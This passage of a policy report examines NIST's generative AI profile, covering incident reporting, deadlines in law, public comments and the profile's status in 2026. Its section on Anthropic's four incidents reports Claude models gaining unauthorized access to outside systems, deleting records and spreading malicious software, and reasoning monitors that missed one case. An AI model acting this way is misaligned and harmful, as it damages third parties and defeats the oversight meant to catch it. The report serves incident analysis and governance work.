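The imaginary electricity supplier illustrates the main actions. Its chatbot has been in service for four months when the developer updates the underlying model. During an outage, a customer writes that her "concentrator has stopped", meaning the machine that supplies her oxygen. The supplier's emergency filter does not recognize the word. The old model would have passed the message to staff anyway, but the new one explains how to reset a meter, and she spends the night in hospital. This is an incident under the profile's definition because the system contributed to harm to a person's health.

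MG-4.3-002 recommends recording errors and near-misses as well as harm. Staff search the chatbot's logs and find 11 similar messages that the filter missed, none of which led to an injury. Those 11 are not incidents under the definition, but they show that the problem goes beyond one unusual message. GV-4.3-002 suggests nine fields for the incident report, including the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The model's version, the most important detail here, has no separate field, but the supplier can add one.

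The supplier then conducts an after-action review (MG-4.3-001) to check whether staff followed the response procedures and whether the procedures worked. It also analyzes root causes (MG-4.2-002). The developer had announced the update, but its email went to the purchasing department, and nobody told the testers to run the 100 emergency messages again.

MG-4.3-003 recommends making any reports that the law requires. NIST's two examples, leaked health records and vehicle crashes, don't apply here. The supplier's lawyers have to find out whether the rules for electricity companies cover the case.

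Under GV-2.1-001, the supplier should have procedures for telling others, including people who may be affected, about incidents. It writes to the customer in hospital and to the 11 others, informs the developer, and submits a report to the AI Incident Database.

The supplier has behaved well, but it could have done much less without contradicting the profile. GV-2.1-001 lists databases as possible reporting channels but does not require a report to any of them or to a regulator. No action sets a deadline for disclosure. MG-2.4-003 mentions timelines, but these are set by the organization and apply to fixing the problem. The profile also has no severity scale. GV-6.2-007 recommends asking vendors to report "serious incidents" but does not define "serious", so the supplier and the developer would have to agree on a definition in their contract.

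### Deadlines in law

Lawmakers have since set recipients and deadlines for some companies, mainly the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
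| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Usually 15 days | Postponed with the other high-risk rules |

SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. In the EU, the high-risk rules now start in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the matching duty to report incidents has little practical effect yet.

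SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly than the profile does. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that amendments limited some categories of "critical safety incident" to those that result in harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are confidential, so the public may not learn of a danger reported to the state.

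The electricity supplier would probably fall outside all four rows of the table, because it does not develop frontier models and a customer service chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. The profile's voluntary advice is still relevant to such a company, as are any rules for its industry.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, illustrates the profile's definition. In it, the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

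At least two of the four incidents probably meet the definition. In one, a model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, malicious software from a model ran on 15 outside systems, and the model reached a security company's database. These events plausibly harmed property and may have breached privacy law. The incident with an internal research model is less clear. That model stopped after concluding that its target was real, and Anthropic describes unauthorized access but no deleted records. It is unclear from the definition whether access alone is a harm.

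The profile's definition of an incident does deal well with two other complications. It includes the development of AI systems, so harm during a test counts even if the model is not yet on sale. It also does not depend on the cause, and the harm to the organizations was the same even though Anthropic's explanation of the events changed. In July, Anthropic considered the events closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to behave as intended. By September, it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

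Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. That was quick, but the earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything. The profile sets no deadline for either interval. SB 53 sets deadlines, but its incident categories probably did not cover these events, since Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries.

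The fourth incident shows how much disclosure depends on good records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed the incident because the search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found it in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

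Automated searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and the monitors missed the incident with the malicious software because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A company that relied on such a monitor to log incidents under MG-4.3-002 might have had no record of the incident to disclose.

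## How have the four considerations been received and used?

NIST published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024, three months before the final version, along with drafts on synthetic content, secure software development and international standards. Early reactions often addressed the drafts as a group. Miller (2024) interviewed Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*. Toner called it "really quite heroic" that an underfunded and understaffed agency had met a six-month deadline. She thought the drafts gave people a shared vocabulary and "more bricks in the wall", but she did not think they solved the problems they covered or that NIST meant them to.

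The public had until 2 June to comment, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). NIST lists 82 submissions on the profile, from technology companies (including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), banks, defense contractors, music publishers, state attorneys general, civil liberties groups and AI safety organizations. Few of the comments or later works directly discuss the four considerations as a set. Most commenters wrote about particular risks and actions, but some of their points relate to one of the four or to NIST's choice of scope.

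### What changed between the draft and the final version

The final version has about half as many actions as the draft. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported 400 actions in the draft, and *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports more than 400.

| | Draft, April 2024 | Final version, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 12 | 12, four of them renamed |
| Suggested actions | About 400 | 212 |
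| Actions marked "foundational" | More than 315 | No such label |
| Systems mainly covered | Dual-use foundation models | Generative foundation models |

The last row comes from a point raised by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which has nearly 400 member companies. SIIA asked NIST to clarify whether the profile covered only "dual-use foundation models", the executive order's term for certain very large, broadly trained models. The final version uses the wider term.

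Other changes match requests from commenters. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, pointed out that two of the draft's risks, "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", overlapped because both covered unwanted content. They suggested limiting the toxicity category to inequality and discrimination. The final version renames that category "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" and puts hateful content under the other heading. SIIA had also asked NIST to connect the risks to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and privacy, and the final version lists the relevant characteristics for each risk. NIST may have received the same suggestions from others or thought of the changes itself.

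NIST had less than eight weeks between the deadline for comments and the approval of the final text, and parts of that text seem rushed. A footnote still uses the old name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", and the text refers readers to tables in Appendix B, which is the list of references.

*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2024), from a consumer advocacy group, refers to the draft's "Appendix on primary considerations", so the four headings cannot have come from the public comments.

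### Comments on the themes and the scope

Content provenance drew several kinds of criticism. Garcia was concerned about privacy. A provenance record can contain sensitive information about a system's user, and making the record harder to notice or remove makes tracking harder for that person to avoid. Garcia added that incomplete or inaccurate records could lead to mistaken copyright claims. He wanted NIST to advise organizations to consider whether tracking was worth these risks.

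SIIA supported provenance techniques in principle but thought the technology was not ready for what the draft profile recommended. NIST's draft report on synthetic content, published the same day, described research gaps and a lack of international standards, yet the profile already included many actions on provenance. SIIA worried that NIST would endorse an imperfect method before better ones were ready. Murray and colleagues cited an action recommending watermarks, blockchain technology or other techniques to track content as one that might depend on further development.

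These criticisms have held up fairly well, since people can still easily remove many watermarks. They are a weaker argument for leaving provenance out, because an organization can keep a record of its training data without new technology.

On testing, Murray and colleagues wanted NIST to make thresholds more prominent, including the capability level at which a developer would pause its work. The draft mentioned minimum thresholds for go/no-go decisions in the third action under Govern 4.3. In the final version, a similar action comes second under Govern 1.3, next to the advice on risk tiers. This position is more prominent, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

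Murray and colleagues also noted that many developers did not yet have internal audit functions or established risk tolerances. This is a problem because the profile's approach to governance assumes that organizations can adapt controls they already have. Unlike a bank, a two-year-old AI company may have no audit program to extend to a chatbot. The researchers suggested sorting actions by the maturity of the organization, but NIST did not do this.

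A broader question was whether generative AI needed separate guidance at all. Before the draft came out, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) responded to NIST's request for information by arguing that organizations should manage generative AI as part of their general AI governance instead of under a separate framework. After the draft came out, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) similarly recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of general AI risks. The profile partly meets this objection because its tables use the AI RMF's subcategories, so an organization that already follows the AI RMF can add the new actions to its existing work. Four freestanding chapters on the considerations would have been closer to a separate framework.

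### Too many actions, too few priorities

SIIA found a contradiction in the draft. NIST advised organizations to prioritize actions according to their own situation, but it also marked some subcategories as "foundational" and described these as the minimum organizations should do. By SIIA's count, the label applied to more than 315 actions, over three quarters of the total. SIIA warned that this could unreasonably burden small and medium-sized companies, particularly for content provenance.

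Murray and colleagues explained that the number was so high because NIST had labeled whole subcategories as foundational, including every action under them, however minor. They recommended labeling each action as core or non-core.

NIST instead removed the label and cut the list to fewer actions than the draft had in its "minimum" set alone. That is an improvement for small companies, but the final version doesn't rank the actions, so a company with time for only 20 gets little help choosing them. NIST could reasonably reply that the right 20 depend on the system and that organizations can use the risk tags to narrow the list. But the tags are not always reliable. Murray and colleagues found one draft action tagged "Unknowns", which was not among the twelve risks, and a few stray tags remain in the final version.

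SIIA also objected that the tables rarely distinguished between developers and the companies that use their models. For example, a company that licenses a model cannot document where the model's training data came from. The final tables still list the relevant tasks only at the bottom, so the electricity supplier in the earlier example would have to work out which actions it can take.

### Voluntary status

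Because the profile is voluntary, companies may concentrate on the risks they can be sued over. Garcia made this argument about intellectual property. A company that infringes copyright may owe damages, which its lawyers can estimate. The harm from a biased answer is harder to estimate and often falls on someone else. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to avoid copyright claims even without NIST's advice, and Garcia feared they would be too cautious. A developer that excludes too much material from its training data may produce a less representative model, which makes bias worse.

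Other commenters wanted firmer requirements for the most powerful systems. In its *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommended independent audits, external oversight and "positive safety cases", in which developers would have to argue affirmatively that a system is safe. SIIA, by contrast, argued that methods for auditing AI were not yet standardized and that NIST should present audits only as suggestions.

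NIST could not have made the profile binding, and an advantage of voluntary guidance is that it can recommend methods that are still immature without forcing anyone to adopt them. But the draft's wording made it less clear that the guidance was voluntary. Miller's article calls the underlying framework voluntary, yet describes the tables as setting out "the exact action organizations must take". NIST probably made that misreading less likely by dropping the "foundational" label.

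### Leaving out speculative risks

Murray and colleagues proposed six more risks: job losses from automation, interference in elections, manipulation or deception of users, accidents from unintended model behavior, failures repeated across many uses of the same model, and humans losing control of advanced systems. MIRI mainly asked for a separate category for misalignment, which it defined as an AI system's objectives or behavior departing from human values, intentions or expectations. It warned that misalignment could eventually threaten human survival.

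NIST added none of these as a category. The final version briefly mentions effects on labor markets and the danger of many organizations relying on the same model. Its Information Integrity category covers disinformation campaigns, which could include some election interference. Misalignment and loss of control are harder to find, which fits NIST's rule of leaving out risks without empirical evidence.

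There is a good case for this rule, since an organization can't easily measure a danger from a system that does not exist, and listing every conceivable danger would have made the profile even longer. But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future", and it cites research in which language models were only minimally more helpful than a search engine for planning biological attacks. NIST included that risk anyway, presumably because the harm could be so severe, and MIRI could have made the same argument for including misalignment.

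New evidence also favors adding misalignment to the profile, because NIST promised that future revisions would add risks as the evidence developed. Anthropic's four incidents fell far short of the loss of control that MIRI feared, but the company found that its models had behaved recklessly, which is evidence of misalignment under MIRI's definition.

NIST left these risks out because of its rule about evidence. The four considerations could have covered them, since testing before release can include tests for deception, and an incident report can describe a model that ignored its instructions.

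### What later users took from the profile

People who build on the profile mostly use its risks, its subcategories or individual actions. For example, the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy controls, published *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* in March 2026. The mapping matches the profile's entries, by subcategory and action ID, to the catalogue's controls. A company that already uses the catalogue can look up which controls correspond to a given part of the profile.

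Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also reused individual actions in their 2025 guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. They went further than NIST on advanced systems, adding material on manipulation, deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities).

Summaries of the profile tend to focus on risks and the actions for managing them. LatticeFlow AI's *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile*, a page by a company that sells AI evaluation tools, describes it as 12 risk categories and more than 200 actions mapped to the AI RMF's functions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the final version as defining risks and explaining how organizations can govern, manage and mitigate them.

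An academic survey from July 2026 comes closest to being an exception. It names three of the four considerations, but as separate measures that the profile introduces. A paper from August 2026 maps its material to the profile's actions and the AI RMF's functions, rather than to the four considerations.

The profile's layout probably explains much of this. An auditor can cite GV-1.3-002 in a spreadsheet and check whether the company has done it, but "content provenance" has no ID or list of actions of its own. The main discussion of the four considerations is in an appendix that starts on page 47, after all the tables. "Governance" is also easily confused with the Govern function, although actions on governance also appear outside that function.

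The four considerations helped determine which actions NIST wrote, so anyone who reuses those actions is indirectly using the considerations too. It is much harder to show that they influenced later laws on labeling and incident reporting, because lawmakers had other reasons to act on both.

### The profile in Texas law

The profile has some legal weight in Texas. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system to encourage people to harm themselves. One of the act's defenses protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with the most recent version of the profile or another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risks.

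The act cites the profile by its full title but does not require anyone to follow it. It also does not specify how many of the 212 actions amount to substantial compliance. A company that ignored the advice on watermarks because it only generates internal reports would presumably still qualify for the defense, but a court might have to decide less obvious cases. The four considerations have no separate role in the defense, although another defense in the same list protects a defendant that discovers its violation through testing, including red-teaming.

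Evidence of similar provisions elsewhere is weak. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned reference page, lists Colorado and Virginia alongside Texas as states with safe harbors, which are legal protections for companies that meet certain conditions. But it describes the safe harbors as referring to the AI RMF, which is a different document from the profile.

### Status in December 2026

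On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to produce the profile. The revocation did not withdraw the profile or affect the basis of the AI RMF, which NIST had written at the direction of Congress. A June 2026 copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still presents the profile as current guidance.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 threatens parts of the profile more directly. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the online edition of the framework, the plan instructs the agency to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change from the AI RMF. The instruction does not name the profile, but the profile covers related subjects under Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts.

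If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, content provenance would probably be the most affected of the four considerations. NIST justifies much of its provenance advice by citing Information Integrity, a risk it defines partly in terms of misinformation campaigns. It could keep the advice and cite fraud or copyright instead, but it would have to rewrite some of the text and tags.

Work on AI incidents has had more support from the new administration. *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the American National Standards Institute, quotes a recommendation that NIST work with industry to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its report in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including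 sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The profile left both largely to the organizations involved.

NIST appears not to have published a revised version of either the AI RMF or the generative AI profile by early December 2026. In August it still described the AI RMF revision as in progress. It has continued to build on the framework while revising it, and in April it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. If NIST renumbers the framework's subcategories, the generative AI profile's action IDs will no longer match them, and neither will mappings such as the Secure Controls Framework's.

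The "SI" in the title of the workshop report stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have not applied the term consistently. NIST's topic page from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name after an update on 30 September.

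NIST's newer publications use the new term but cover narrower subjects than the profile. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model. The draft is relevant to testing before release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, open for comment until 18 December. Neither appears to replace the profile or the AI RMF.

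A replacement for the profile might get a new number, as the draft on attacks did. That draft continues NIST's AI 100-2 series but is numbered SP 2400-102. If NIST gave the profile a new title and number too, Texas courts might have to decide whether the renamed document was the "most recent version" of the one named in the act.
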